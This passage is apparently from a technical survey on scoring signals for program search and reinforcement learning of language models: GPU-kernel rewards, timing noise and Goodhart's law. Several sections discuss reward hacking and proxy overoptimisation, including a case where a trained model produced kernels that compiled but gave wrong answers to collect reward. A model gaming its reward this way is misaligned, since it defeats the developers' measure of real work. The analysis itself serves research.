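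*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) provides the strongest statistical evidence of no gain from a finer score. The experiment trained a small model on difficult school mathematics and added a finer reward to the usual one for a correct final answer. With a low weight on the finer reward, three configurations with 14 runs each matched the final accuracy of the usual reward to within 3 percentage points. High weights made results worse. Many comparisons in this area report one run per setting, which is too few to reliably detect a difference of 3 points, but this experiment has enough runs to rule out a large effect at low weights.

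### Choosing training data with small models

Companies that train language models face a selection problem that doesn't involve search. They want to know which collection of text will produce the best large model, but they can only afford to test each collection on small models. The usual coarse measure is accuracy on multiple-choice questions. A finer measure is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer.

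Small models often do no better than guessing, so accuracy barely distinguishes the collections. On 1,000 questions with four options each, guessing gets an average of 25 percent right, with a standard error of 1.4 points. The probability a model assigns to the correct answer can rise from 0.20 to 0.24 without any answer changing from wrong to right.

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson and colleagues (2025) compared such measures on 25 collections of text. For each of the 300 possible pairs, they checked whether the collection that scored better with small models was also better with models of a billion parameters. At most small sizes, the probability of the correct answer, or of all the answer options together, predicted the better collection at least as well as any other measure. But accuracy tended to overtake both once the small models used more than about a tenth of the large models' computing.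 In some cases, predictions from these two probabilities got worse as the small models grew.

So the finer measure mainly makes it possible to decide with less compute. Continuous measures that also penalise probability on wrong answers behaved more like accuracy, which suggests that what a measure captures matters more than how smooth it is. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), which builds on the same 25 collections, similarly reports that the most common continuous measure, a model's error in predicting ordinary text, is a poor guide to how well the model does on later tasks.

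### Software testing and solver tuning

Software testing seems ideal for a direct comparison, because a tool could score the same branch by distance or by yes or no. The experiments discussed earlier varied something other than the scoring method. Sahin and colleagues compared guided search with a random walk, so the difference of 16 percentage points in executed code reflects the effect of guidance as a whole rather than the effect of finer scores alone.

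Han and colleagues kept the distance-based score but changed the spacing of the inputs, compressing stretches where the score is flat so that a single step crosses more of them. With the same time budget, their hill climber covered more branches than an ordinary one, and did so faster. This supports the idea that flat regions slow a search, but it doesn't show how much worse a yes-or-no score would have done.

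The evidence on solver tuning has the same gap. Sun and colleagues used PAR-2 to guide their searches for better logic solvers, and Graham and colleagues compared scoring curves on runs that had already finished. Neither result shows what a search guided by the number of solved tasks would have found.

### Advice and evidence from systems research

After working on ten systems problems, Cheng and colleagues recommend "smooth and deterministic scoring functions". They didn't compare a smooth score with a coarse one, so their advice to use smooth scores is based on experience. They suggest giving broken programs a low score instead of zero, because a broken program may contain a good idea.

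In a related test, the model was allowed to repair programs that failed. One program that had hit a 600-second limit took 2.6 seconds after repair and was the best of its run. This shows that failed programs can be worth keeping, but the gain came from the repair.

The second half of the advice, that the same program should always get the same score, has more evidence behind it. On one of the ten problems, which used a network simulator with slightly random start times, GEPA rejected 89 to 97 percent of the proposed programs, apparently because chance differences in score made good proposals look bad. OpenEvolve did better, and Cheng and colleagues think the diversity of its population averaged out the noise. But the systems differ in many ways, and nobody ran them with the randomness switched off. Cheng and colleagues also suggest evaluating each program several times and using the median,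 which seems sensible anyway.

The one direct test of detail concerns what the model reads. The task was to schedule jobs with deadlines on cheap cloud machines that the provider can withdraw at any moment. Cheng and colleagues gave the model three levels of feedback on its earlier programs:

| Feedback | What the model saw | Cost savings |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Total cost only | 7.7% |
| Moderate | The five worst scenarios | 13.0% |
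| Detailed | A breakdown for every scenario | 10.2% |

The moderate version performed best, and Cheng and colleagues think the detailed one led the model to tailor its programs to particular scenarios. That explanation is plausible, but three figures are too few to establish it. The result also isn't evidence about fitness signals, because a search can select programs by one coarse number and still show the model exactly where they failed. Jiang and colleagues found that hiding the scores from the model made little difference, so a list of failures probably helps because it suggests what to change, which a score alone does not.

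### Speed, final quality or neither

| Finer score | Gain over the coarse one |
|---|---|
| Plain share of tests (Li and colleagues) | Faster early learning in one set-up, no reliable gain in the end |
| Reward for each move (*Autonomous Diffractometry*) | Faster learning, same final result |
| Probability of the correct answer (*DataDecide*) | Good decisions from smaller models |
| Weighted tests plus full success (*Beyond Binary*) | Better final result |
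| Partial credit with some invalid tests (*Robust Code RL*) | Better final result |
| Reward for progress (*Tev*) | Better final result |
| Partial credit for ordering (*Document Reconstruction*) | Better final result for one of two models |
| Small extra reward in mathematics (*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*) | None |

Finer scores improved the final result mainly when the coarse score gave almost no signal or was often wrong. When the coarse score already worked, finer scores at most made the search faster.

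Whether a finer score finds better programs or only finds them faster also depends on when the search stops. Li and colleagues trained until the early lead had gone, but Gestrin and Seipp's runs were still finding better heuristics when they ended after 320 iterations. Even if the blended score only made their search faster, it would have given them a better heuristic by the time they stopped. I think this is the best argument for a finer score in searches where each candidate takes a lot of computation to test, although nobody has yet shown the effect for planning heuristics.

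## When does a coarser score work better?

A fine score ranks almost every pair of candidates, including pairs it cannot rank reliably. Two runs of the same program rarely take exactly the same time, so a search that scores by time can rank a program above an identical copy. Also, when a search averages scores that have no upper limit, a huge gain on a few easy tasks can outweigh the results on all the others.

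### How noise affects a ranking

Suppose candidate A is really *d* percent faster than candidate B, and each measured time varies randomly around its true value with a standard deviation of σ percent. If the search measures each candidate once, it ranks A first with probability Φ(*d*/(σ√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 2, the ranking is right 96 percent of the time for a gap of 5 percent, but only 64 percent of the time for a gap of 1 percent.

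If a coarse score gives two candidates the same value, the choice between them is random and right half the time, so even a noisy ranking is slightly better. Noise does more harm when a method treats small differences as if they were large, as GRPO does. If eight programs are equally fast but their measured times differ by one percent through luck, GRPO's update is as strong as if some were twice as fast. Archives have a related problem, because a program that enters a cell through one lucky measurement stays there until another program beats that measurement.

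Noise also affects coarse scores, but only near the boundaries between levels. Suppose a candidate earns an extra point for being 5 percent faster than a baseline, again with σ = 2. A candidate no faster than the baseline gets the point by luck in about 0.6 percent of measurements, while one exactly 5 percent faster gets it half the time.

### Easy tasks with huge gains

The best data on outliers come from GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors and do most of the computing in neural networks. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write these kernels. The tasks came from KernelBench, a collection of 250 pieces of code written with PyTorch, a neural network library. For each one, the model has to write a faster kernel that gives the same output.

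The final kernels were 3.12 times as fast as the original code on average, but the median speed-up was only 1.42. On three quarters of the tasks, the speed-up was 2.25 or less. The best kernel was 120 times as fast and alone accounts for 15 percent of the average.

One of the large gains, a 64-fold speed-up, mostly reflects how wasteful the original code was. That code multiplied a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere off its diagonal, by another matrix as if both were full. The new kernel multiplies each row of the other matrix by a single number. A 1.3-fold speed-up may take far more skill on a task where the original code is already good.

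An outlier can also distort the comparison within a single task. For example, GRPO might sample eight programs, of which four match the original speed, three are 1.5 times as fast and one is 64 times as fast. After subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, their values are −0.39, −0.36 and +2.65, respectively. Training would then discourage the three programs with modest speed-ups almost as strongly as the four that were no faster. If each program instead got 3 points for a clear speed-up and 1 point otherwise, the values would be +1 for the four faster programs and −1 for the rest.

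### Four levels against raw speed

Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CUDA Agent*, tested a reward of this kind against raw speed. They trained a large language model to write, test and improve kernels over many turns. PyTorch normally runs one operation at a time, but it also has a compiler, torch.compile, which combines operations to save time. The reward compares a kernel with both:

| Reward | Condition |
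|---|---|
| −1 | The kernel fails the correctness check |
| 1 | It is correct but not clearly faster than ordinary PyTorch |
| 2 | It is clearly faster than ordinary PyTorch but not than torch.compile |
| 3 | It is clearly faster than both |

"Clearly faster" means that the kernel's running time is more than 5 percent shorter than the baseline's. Dai and colleagues scored kernels in levels because tasks differ so much in difficulty that scoring by raw speed-up would reward easy kernels and outliers.

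For comparison, they trained a version whose reward for a correct kernel was torch.compile's time divided by the kernel's time. Incorrect kernels again got −1. The table gives results on the 250 KernelBench tasks. Speed-ups are geometric means over the correct kernels.

| Result | Four levels | Raw speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 98.8% | 96.8% |
| Faster than ordinary PyTorch | 98.4% | 90.4% |
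| Faster than torch.compile | 96.8% | 60.4% |
| Speed-up over ordinary PyTorch | 2.60× | 1.70× |
| Speed-up over torch.compile | 2.11× | 1.25× |

The two versions were about equally good at writing correct kernels, but the one trained with levels beat torch.compile on 242 tasks, compared with 151 for the one trained on raw speed. The levels also led to larger speed-ups, although they give no extra reward for being more than 5 percent faster than both baselines. Part of the margin beyond 5 percent probably comes from the evaluation, which counts the fastest correct kernel that the agent produced in up to 200 turns. But the same rule applied to the version trained on raw speed.

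Outliers are a more likely cause of the difference than noise, because Dai and colleagues ran each measurement on a dedicated GPU, used warm-up runs and repeated timing, and excluded training tasks that ordinary PyTorch finished in under a millisecond.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The paper gives one result per reward, and the share of kernels faster than torch.compile is very close to the criterion for the top reward level. The raw reward also ignores ordinary PyTorch, so the two rewards differ in more than coarseness. The geometric mean gives little weight to outliers, and the arithmetic mean, which the raw reward increases more directly, might show a smaller gap. Still, a difference of 91 tasks is large. The experiment shows that levels can beat a fine score that has an outlier problem, but not whether they would beat one without that problem.

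### Capped and logarithmic rewards

Other researchers have kept a continuous reward for kernels and changed its shape. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) is an early example with no cap on the reward. An incorrect kernel scores 0, and a correct one scores 0.3 plus its speed-up over ordinary PyTorch. A correct kernel that runs at half the speed of PyTorch therefore gets 0.8, and one that runs at twice the speed gets 2.3. Baronio and colleagues chose this weighting after trying several on models of different sizes.

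Training with this score worked even though the reward was uncapped. With 16 attempts per task, the share of tasks with a correct kernel rose from 56 to 82 percent. The average speed-up of the best attempt, counting failures as zero, rose from 0.53 to 1.10.

Two designs from 2026 use logarithms and a cap. Mahmud, Ahmed and Jannesari (2026), in *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation*, reward the base-2 logarithm of the speed-up, limited to the range from −0.5 to 4. Each doubling of speed adds one point until the kernel is 16 times as fast. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AMDKernelVault*, who train a model for AMD's graphics processors, square the logarithm. A speed-up of *s*, where *s* is at least 1, earns

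min(0.375 × (log₂ *s*)², 1.5),

which reaches its maximum at *s* = 4. The table compares the rewards for a correct kernel, assuming for simplicity that all of them use the same baseline. The last two columns leave out the separate points for correctness.

| Speed-up | Raw ratio | Four levels | Capped logarithm | Capped squared logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02× | 1.02 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.0003 |
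| 1.1× | 1.1 | 3 | 0.14 | 0.007 |
| 2× | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.375 |
| 4× | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 64× | 64 | 3 | 4 | 1.5 |

Squaring the logarithm makes the reward almost flat near a speed-up of 1, where timing noise matters most. A kernel that appears 2 percent faster by chance gets almost no reward for it, and there is no threshold where a tiny difference changes the score by a whole point. The cap limits the reward for any single very fast kernel. Liu and colleagues say training is not very sensitive to the exact cap, but give no figures for this.

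Mahmud and colleagues also penalise kernels with unstable running times. The penalty is half the standard deviation of the running time divided by its average. A kernel whose standard deviation is 10 percent of its average therefore loses 0.05 points, about as much as it would lose by being 3.4 percent slower.

A reward can also have too few levels among low scores. Liu and colleagues start with a model that succeeds about 6 percent of the time. If the reward only distinguished success from failure, all eight programs in a group would get the same score 61 percent of the time. They therefore give 0.4 points to a kernel that compiles, plus 1.0 if it is also correct. Baronio and colleagues tried rewarding compilation too, but their model then produced kernels that compiled and gave wrong answers. The different starting models may explain the disagreement, since Baronio and colleagues deliberately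 chose one that already succeeded fairly often.

They also credit promising failures in another way, by rewarding a kernel for the later versions it leads to. Their model revises each kernel several times, and the reward for one version includes 0.4 times the score of the next version, 0.16 times the score of the one after that, and so on. If a broken kernel leads to a slow one that scores 0.8 and then to a fast one that scores 2.3, the broken kernel gets a reward of 0.69.

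### Measuring time more carefully

A better measurement can make a coarser score unnecessary. For CUDA-L1, Li and colleagues used the following procedure:

1. Reserve a whole GPU for each evaluation, because sharing one made times vary much more even when it seemed lightly used.
2. Run the original code and the candidate in pairs and in random order, because whichever runs second benefits from a warmed-up processor.
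3. Repeat this for 30 minutes, which allows between tens of thousands and a million rounds.
4. Divide the results into seven groups and average each group. Discard the evaluation if the averages differ too much, and otherwise take their median.
5. Cut the speed-up to two decimals, rounding towards 1, so that 1.118 becomes 1.11 and 0.992 becomes 1.00.
6. Repeat the measurement on another GPU if the speed-up is above 3 or more than twice the previous record. Accept it only if the two results differ by less than 10 percent.

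Running four times as many trials halves the random error, but it doesn't correct for the slowdown if the machine is busy throughout. Running the candidate and the original side by side does, because the load slows both. The fifth step makes the score slightly coarser so that a difference in the third decimal doesn't count as progress.

Li and colleagues still limit large rewards. They subtract the average reward, divide by the standard deviation and clip the result to between -1.5 and 1.5. In the example with eight programs, this would reduce the outlier's value from 2.65 to 1.5, but it would not restore the difference between the programs with and without a 1.5-fold speed-up, because the outlier has already inflated the standard deviation. A logarithm or cap works better if it is applied before the standard deviation is calculated.

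The procedure takes half an hour per candidate, so 320 candidates, as in one run of the planning experiment, add up to 160 hours for a single task.

### What carries over to evolutionary search

All these rewards are used to train a model, so their size affects how much the model changes. But many evolutionary searches use scores only to decide which of two candidates is better. In those searches, taking the logarithm of the speed-up on a single task makes no difference, because the candidates stay in the same order.

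Outliers matter again when a search averages over tasks. Suppose one candidate is 64 times as fast as the baseline on one of 100 tasks and matches it on the other 99. Its average speed-up is 1.63, so it beats a candidate that is 1.5 times as fast on every task. Gestrin and Seipp's blended score prevents this. One task can add at most 0.0075 through speed alone, whereas a 1.5-fold speed-up on all 100 could add up to 0.089. Their score is already logarithmic and capped, so the result from *CUDA Agent* does not justify replacing it with levels.

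CUDA-L1 also offers a closer parallel to evolution, because each prompt includes two earlier programs with their scores. The system sorts stored programs into bands by score, favours the higher bands, and picks programs within a band with equal odds, so small score differences within a band don't affect which programs it picks. The average speed-up was 3.12 with this method, 2.14 with random picking and 3.21 with a system of islands. Coarse bands were evidently good enough for choosing examples, although Li and colleagues didn't compare them with a version that used exact scores within each band.

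Noise is a more direct problem. When Gestrin and Seipp had to move some late iterations to busier machines, new heuristics were compared against scores stored from less busy machines. Such a search can seem to have stopped improving even though its candidates are still getting better.

A small slowdown could distort the blended score. If every task takes 10 percent longer, the score can fall by 0.021, while the nine runs that started from FF raised it by only about 0.02 to 0.07 in total. The same slowdown would barely change the success count, because FF has at least 30 percent to spare on every training task. This is an advantage of the coarser score, but re-measuring the stored heuristics on the same machines would also solve the problem.

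Gestrin and Seipp's 30-second minimum for time limits also reduces noise. Without it, a task that FF solves in 0.65 seconds would have a limit of about 0.85 seconds, and a brief interruption could turn a success into a failure.

Search systems coped differently with noise in the network simulator that Cheng and colleagues used. GEPA fully evaluates a new program only if it beats its parent on a small sample of cases, and it rejected the great majority of proposals there. With one of the two language models, all three GEPA runs ended at 68.97 points, the same score as the published algorithm. OpenEvolve averaged 92.24 with the same model. Two runs of a third system, ShinkaEvolve, differed by 14.71 points despite having the same setup.

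Noise probably doesn't explain all of GEPA's rejections. A proposal that is as good as its parent should win about half the time if both get a fresh measurement. About 90 percent of proposals were rejected, so either most of them really were worse, or the parents had lucky scores that few proposals could match.

A search could copy the 5 percent rule and replace a stored program only if the new one is better by a fixed margin. This avoids most accidental replacements, but it also blocks gradual progress. With a margin of 3 percent, the search would discard every improvement of 1 percent, even if ten of them together would make the program 10 percent faster.

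### A check before a long search

A short test can show whether a fine score is worth using:

1. Score one candidate many times. The standard deviation of the results is the noise.
2. Score many different candidates once each. The standard deviation of these results includes both the noise and the real differences between candidates.
3. Subtract the square of the noise from the square of the second figure, and take the square root. This estimates the typical real difference.
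4. Count how many pairs of these candidates tie on the coarse score.

The repeated measurements should use the same mix of machines and times of day as the search. Twenty runs in a row on an otherwise idle computer would miss the kind of problem that Gestrin and Seipp had.

Suppose someone scores a starting heuristic 20 times and finds a standard deviation of 0.004. Forty edited versions, scored once each, have a standard deviation of 0.005. The real spread between versions is then √(0.005² − 0.004²) = 0.003, smaller than the noise.

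If both the noise and the real differences follow a normal distribution, the chance of ranking a random pair correctly is

1/2 + arctan(real spread/noise)/π.

With a ratio of 0.75, this comes to 70 percent. Averaging four measurements per candidate halves the noise and raises the figure to 81 percent.

Now suppose that 32 of the 40 versions solve all 100 tasks, four solve 99, and the other four each solve a different, smaller number. Of the 780 possible pairs, 502 (64 percent) tie. If the count ranks 95 percent of the remaining pairs correctly and a coin toss settles the ties, 66 percent of all pairs will be ranked correctly.

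| Score | Tied pairs | Correctly ranked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Time-based, one measurement | None | 70% |
| Time-based, average of four | None | 81% |
| Time-based, one measurement, twice the noise | None | 61% |
| Success count | 64% | 66% |

The time-based score is slightly better at the original noise level, but the count is better if the noise doubles. Measuring each candidate four times would be better still, if the search has enough compute or can manage with a quarter as many candidates.

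These percentages are only a rough guide because they give all mistakes equal weight. A noisy fine score mostly misranks candidates that are nearly equal, which does little harm, whereas candidates that tie on the count can differ greatly in speed. With 20 measurements, the noise estimate is also uncertain by about 16 percent, so a close result needs more runs.

### Replacing time with a fixed count

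Counting steps instead of seconds also avoids timing noise. One could count the situations a planner evaluates before it finds a plan, which is the measure behind one axis of Gestrin and Seipp's archive. If the planner makes no random choices, this number doesn't depend on how busy the machine is.

The number of evaluations would have a serious gap as a fitness signal because it ignores how long each evaluation takes. The best heuristic that Gestrin and Seipp evolved from FF is a pure speed-up, so it would score exactly the same as FF, and the search would get no signal of progress. A heuristic that halves the number of evaluations but takes ten times as long for each would score better, although it makes the planner five times slower.

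A time limit would also bring back some of the noise, because whether a task counts as solved could still depend on timing. The search would need to limit the number of evaluations instead and find another way to stop very slow heuristics.

Step counts work better when all steps take about the same time. One problem in Cheng and colleagues' study is to order database transactions so that they finish as early as possible. The simulator assumes that every operation takes one unit of time, so a given order always gets the same score. The best evolved method for ordering transactions in advance cut the total time by 60 percent compared with the best published method for a related problem. The saving on a real database could differ, because real operations do not all take equally long.

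For GPU kernels, Mahmud and colleagues estimate part of the reward from the code. A small neural network takes features such as how a kernel accesses memory and how often its parallel parts have to wait for each other, and learns to give the faster of two kernels a higher score. Each training pair combines a kernel from the fastest quarter for a task with one from the slowest quarter, so in most pairs the difference in speed is far larger than the timing noise. The resulting score is continuous and is always the same for the same features. They add it to the measured speed-up, so a kernel still has to run fast to earn the full reward.

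## Why can the candidate with the best score be worse at the goal?

The heuristic with the highest training score in the planning experiment, 0.64, solved only 306 of the 720 held-out tasks. The best evolved heuristic solved 368, with a training score of at most 0.606. Nine of the 19 hand-made heuristics that Gestrin and Seipp tested also solved more than 306, including one that simply counts unmet goals. The high scorer earned its score by solving training tasks quickly, not by exploiting a gap in the scoring program.

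The table shows how it failed on the held-out tasks, along with another evolved heuristic of a similar design.

| Heuristic | Solved | Out of time | Out of memory during search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest training score | 306 | 7 | 358 |
| Similar evolved heuristic | 333 | 3 | 335 |
| Goal counting | 334 | 2 | 336 |
| Best evolved heuristic | 368 | 294 | 10 |

The high-scoring candidate does little computation per situation. Before the search starts, it computes how far each part of the task can be from its goal, such as the distance from every possible location of a parcel to its address. During the search, it mostly looks up these distances and computes their weighted sum. The best evolved heuristic, a variant of FF, is much slower per situation but guides the search better.

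The planner has to store the situations it generates. If each takes 100 bytes, the 8 gigabytes it may use can hold 80 million. A heuristic that handles 200,000 situations per second fills this memory in 400 seconds, and one that handles 20,000 per second fills it in 4,000. The training tasks have time limits between 30 and about 190 seconds, so neither heuristic would run out of memory there, and the faster one would get through ten times as many situations. The held-out tasks allow 1,800 seconds, but the faster heuristic would run out of memory after 400 seconds, while the slower one could run for the full time.

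The speeds and sizes in this example are invented, but the results fit the explanation. On the held-out tasks, too, the high scorer leads the other heuristics at first and falls behind as the time limit grows, so its high training score did reflect its speed. Poor guidance in the eight held-out domains may also have contributed to its falling behind. Rerunning the heuristic with more memory would show how many of the 358 tasks it could still solve.

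This example is a single heuristic from a run with an earlier configuration. That run limited the models' output so tightly that about 59 percent of its iterations produced no program, and the search evaluated only about 131 candidates. Gestrin and Seipp chose the other highlighted heuristics by their held-out results, so they can't be used to estimate how often the training score is misleading. The training score was informative across groups of runs, since the blind start produced both the highest training scores and the best held-out result.

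### The kinds of Goodhart's law

A common wording of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Embedded Agency* (2019) traces the law to a 1975 remark by the economist Charles Goodhart about statistical regularities that collapse when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it. Only one of them, *adversarial* Goodhart, requires someone to game the measure, and scorer exploits closely resemble it.

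In *regressional* Goodhart, the score tracks the goal imperfectly, so part of the top scorer's lead is probably luck. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. In the planning experiment, a heuristic could score well because its design happens to suit the ten training domains.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when a relationship holds in the ordinary range but changes outside it. A faster heuristic usually solves more tasks, but at very high speeds memory becomes the limit and more speed no longer helps. The reversal in the planning experiment looks like a case of this.

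*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the score and the goal are correlated for a reason other than the score's effect on the goal. Good guidance makes a planner faster and also lets it solve harder tasks, so speed and the number of solved tasks are correlated. But a search can also raise speed by making the code more efficient without changing the guidance. The faster version of FF, which solved two more held-out tasks, is an example.

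### How much of a high score is luck

The effect of chance is easy to calculate if score and goal both follow a normal distribution. Measure both in standard deviations from the average candidate, and suppose their correlation is 0.6. Then

goal = 0.6 × score + 0.8 × (everything the score misses),

where the last term is an independent normal variable and 0.8 is √(1 − 0.6²). The best score among 320 random candidates is about 2.9 on average. The expected goal value of that candidate is 0.6 × 2.9 ≈ 1.7, although the candidate that is truly best at the goal also stands at about 2.9.

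| Correlation | Top score | Expected goal value of the top scorer | Chance that it beats the runner-up at the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 66% |
| 0.6 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 56% |
| 0.3 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 53% |

With a correlation of 0.6, the top scorer is barely more likely than the runner-up to be the better of the two at the goal. However, it falls below the average at the goal only about 2 percent of the time. Searching more also keeps helping, since with 3,200 candidates the top score rises to about 3.5 and the expected goal value to 2.1. So chance of this kind makes the winner do worse at the goal than its score suggests, but a higher score still means a better candidate on average.

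Real candidates build on earlier ones, so they are not random draws. The calculation therefore describes the final choice between finished programs better than it describes the search.

*Embedded Agency* calls regressional Goodhart the easiest form to beat, since Bayes' rule corrects for it. In the example, the correction is to multiply every score by 0.6. If all scores are equally reliable, this lowers the estimates and leaves the ranking unchanged. The ranking can change if some candidates have been tested less than others, because their scores need a larger correction.

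### When the errors have heavy tails

The problem is much worse if the score is occasionally wrong by a huge amount. Suppose score = goal + error, where the goal is normally distributed as before and the error follows a Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve in the middle but produces extreme values far more often. Half of the errors are smaller than 1 in size, so most scores are reasonable.

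| Score | Expected goal value with normal errors | Expected goal value with Cauchy errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 |

(The normal errors have a standard deviation of 1. They would practically never produce the last two scores.)

When scoring errors follow a Cauchy distribution, a candidate that scores 100 is probably worse than one that scores 3. An extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error, so it is almost no evidence of how well the candidate meets the goal. Among 320 candidates, the top score is above 100 more often than not. Picking the top scorer is then hardly better than picking at random, even though the score is informative for most candidates.

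El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the effect of optimising a score depends on the tail distribution of the gap between score and goal. They call Goodhart's law *weak* if optimising the score too far is useless for the goal, and *strong* if it does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that this gap is independent of the goal.

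A few extreme values can distort an average of uncapped speed-ups. The blended score caps how much each task can add, but its errors can still be large when something affects many tasks at once, such as a difference in time limits.

### Proxies that leave something out

Even a score without random error can mislead if it ignores part of what people want. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse this case mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, but a machine optimises a proxy that includes only some of them. Limited resources force a trade-off between the attributes.

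One example is a system that recommends content. Its designers want to maximize the sum of advertising revenue, meaningful engagement, variety and community well-being. The squares of these four amounts can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of variety and well-being, for a total of 16. As it shifts resources towards the proxy, the total first rises to 20, when all four amounts are 5. The proxy can increase further, up to a maximum at about 7.1 units each of revenue and engagement and none of the others. The total is then 14.1, less than at the start.

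Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the machine could reduce a missing attribute a little and use the freed resources to raise one in the proxy, so the optimisation would not have settled.

A second theorem gives the condition for unlimited harm. The possible states at or above any given level of usefulness must form a closed and bounded set. If they do, and a missing attribute can fall far enough, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes usefulness below any chosen level.

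These assumptions only partly fit program search. The model requires a trade-off at the limit of what is possible, but an early candidate is usually far from that limit, and one edit can improve it in every respect. The model also assumes that optimisation continues until the proxy cannot rise further, whereas Gestrin and Seipp's runs stopped while scores were still rising. Finally, the number of solved tasks cannot fall below zero. The theorems therefore explain why a long search may eventually improve the score by worsening whatever it omits, such as memory use, but they do not predict when this will start or how severe it will be.

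Rewarding something that is useful only as a step towards the goal creates a related problem. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), reaching the real goal earns a large reward *M*, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. A proxy also gives *M*/20 for each step spent at an intermediate stage. If the agent can reach the real goal only once in 1,000 steps, pursuing it earns an average of *M*/1,000 per step, so an agent that maximises the proxy stays at the intermediate stage. Similarly, if solving tasks faster is valuable mainly as a step towards solving harder ones, a search may keep collecting credit for speed without ever solving harder tasks.

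Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, call a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. They prove that if an agent can choose any random mixture of actions, a proxy is unhackable only in trivial cases or when it ranks all behaviours exactly as the true reward does. For a finite set of candidates, such as the programs in an archive, a proxy can be unhackable without matching that ranking exactly. Gestrin and Seipp's score does not meet the definition if the goal is to solve the most held-out tasks, because it is higher for the heuristic that solves 306 tasks than for the one that solves 368.

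*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) makes a weaker assumption, that proxy and true reward correlate for a reference policy, an existing way of behaving. Reward hacking then means optimising the proxy but earning less true reward than the reference policy does. The paper proposes penalising behaviour that leads to situations the reference policy rarely visits, where the correlation may no longer hold. In planning, the reference could be the hand-made heuristics, for which researchers can measure how well a training score predicts the held-out count. That correlation is a less reliable guide to an evolved heuristic the less the heuristic resembles the hand-made ones.

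### How quality rises and then falls

The best-known measurements of this rise and fall come from language models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used two reward models, networks that grade a language model's answers. A "gold" model stood in for human judgement, and a smaller proxy learned to imitate its grades. As the researchers optimised answers for the proxy's grade, that grade kept rising, but the gold grade rose and then fell.

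One of their methods is close to evolutionary selection. It samples *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy grade. The gold grade, relative to the start, follows the curve

*d*(*α* − *βd*),

where *α* and *β* are constants that depend on the proxy (this *α* is not the blend weight) and *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones. The curve peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*), and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone.

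For choosing the best of *n* samples, the distance *d* is given by *d*² = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. This gives *d* ≈ 2.2 for 320 samples and 3.1 for 32,000, so taking a hundred times as many samples increases the distance by only 40 percent. An evolutionary search can move much further with the same number of candidates, because it generates new candidates from the best earlier ones.

These curves are a poor guide to what current systems will do. The 2022 paper warned that its models were too weak to manipulate the proxy on purpose and that its laws might break down once models could. Nobody seems to have fitted a comparable curve for evolved planning heuristics. Doing so would require measuring how many held-out tasks each record-setting program in a run solves.

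### Does faster solving go with better generalisation?

Gestrin and Seipp claim that faster solving correlates with generalisation, but they give no figures. The claim is plausible when the speed comes from better guidance. It is less plausible when the speed comes from faster calculations, and their own high-scoring candidate is a counterexample.

Speed on small tasks can also be misleading because solvers' running times grow at different rates. Suppose solver A is five times as fast as solver B on problems of size 100, but A's time grows as the size to the power of 2.5 and B's as the size to the power of 1.5. They take the same time at size 500, and A takes five times as long as B at size 2,500.

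*Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* (Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra, 2026) describes this problem in a search that used language models to design solvers for logic puzzles. Each solver simulates a physical system that comes to rest when it reaches a solution, and solvers are judged by how many simulation steps they take. A solver that looks fast on puzzles with up to about 100 variables may scale poorly beyond 1,000, but testing every design on large puzzles would take too much computation.

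The researchers ran the same search with different scores. They measured success by *reach*, the largest tested puzzle size at which a solver finishes more than half of 100 puzzles within its budget. Every run started from a solver with a reach of 453.

| Score that guided the search | Reach after 56 new designs |
|---|---|
| Share of puzzles solved at size 320 | 453 |
| Average-log score, two runs | 453 and 453 |
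| Graded score written by a language model | 905 |
| Predicted cost at size 2,000, two runs | 1,280 and 640 |
| Consensus of many scores | 905 |

The share solved at size 320 probably left little to improve, since the starting solver could already handle larger puzzles. But the average-log score did no better, so replacing a count with a continuous score is not enough. Predicting the computation needed at a large size, which is closer to the goal, worked better in both runs. After 166 designs, one of these runs had reached 2,560 and produced the fastest solver of the study at that size. The other was still at 640, so a single run is weak evidence of how good a score is.

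The predicted cost also didn't account for how far a design had been tested. In an archive of 414 designs, it ranked second a design that the researchers had tested only up to size 320. The design's costs up to that size fitted a slowly growing curve almost perfectly, and the score extrapolated that curve. A design with a proven reach of 1,810 ranked sixth.

Zhang and colleagues propose a consensus score to reduce such mistakes. A language model writes many scoring functions, 42 in this archive, and each ranks all the designs. A function gets more weight the more its ranking agrees with the others and the newer it is. The consensus ranks the barely tested design 172nd. The consensus can fail if most of the functions share the same error, because their agreement then raises the weight of the flawed functions. It gives a more stable ranking, but the evidence does not show that it finds better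 solvers.

### Overfitting to the training tasks

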